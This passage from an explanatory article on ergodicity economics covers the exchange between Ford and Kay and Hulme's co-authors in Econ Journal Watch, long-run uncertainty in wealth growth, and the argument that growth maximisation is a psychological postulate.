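Eleven supporters of ergodicity economics replied in the same issue, with the neuroscientist Oliver Hulme as first author. Hulme and his co-authors deny that their theory applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains, but they accept that if it did, its results would be trivial and identical to a version of expected utility theory. According to the editors' summary in Econ Journal Watch's *Volume 20, Issue 2, September 2023*, the reply identifies two sources of misunderstanding in the critique.

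Their point also holds over much longer horizons than those in the experiments. For the investor with everything in an asset whose volatility is 20 per cent, the standard deviation of the average growth rate falls from 3.2 percentage points a year over 40 years to 1 point over 400. Her growth rate becomes more predictable, but her final wealth becomes less so. A result one standard deviation above the median is about 3.5 times the median after 40 years, and about 55 times the median after 400.

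This supports Ford and Kay's case, because ranking such wide ranges of outcomes requires some attitude to the remaining risk. In their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024), they respond to each of the two supposed mistakes and set out the issues they think remain.

The forum post about longtermism recommends expected value for single gambles and growth for repeated multiplicative ones. In a comment on the post, Ford notes that any finite series of gambles is also a single gamble. Two rounds of Peters's coin toss, for example, amount to one bet that gains 10.25 per cent on average, so the post's advice is to accept the bet if it is described as a single gamble and refuse it if it is described as two rounds. A growth theorist can avoid this inconsistency by using the logarithm for both, since the expected logarithm for the combined bet is twice that for one round. But she then needs a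 reason to use the logarithm for a gamble that won't be repeated.

### Growth as something people want

Peters hoped to explain attitudes to risk without appealing to psychology, but no equation for wealth implies that people want their wealth to grow as fast as possible. Peters and Adamou acknowledge this when they write that ergodicity economics "postulates" that people maximise growth.

That postulate is a psychological assumption, because it is about what people want, or at least what they behave as if they want. Such assumptions can be useful. Economists often assume that firms maximise profit, and this is useful even though some owners care about other things. A simple goal that applies to everyone is also easier to refute than a utility function fitted to each person. But the theory can't describe individual differences unless people face different dynamics. Doctor and colleagues cite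 a study of 2,939 people in 30 countries that found individual differences.

If the postulate is meant to describe behaviour, experiments and records of people's investments can test it. Whether it is good advice depends on what the money is for. A university that wants its endowment to last for centuries has a fairly good reason to care about long-run growth. Someone saving for her daughter's tuition fees, due in five years, may sensibly choose a slower-growing investment that is more likely to cover them.
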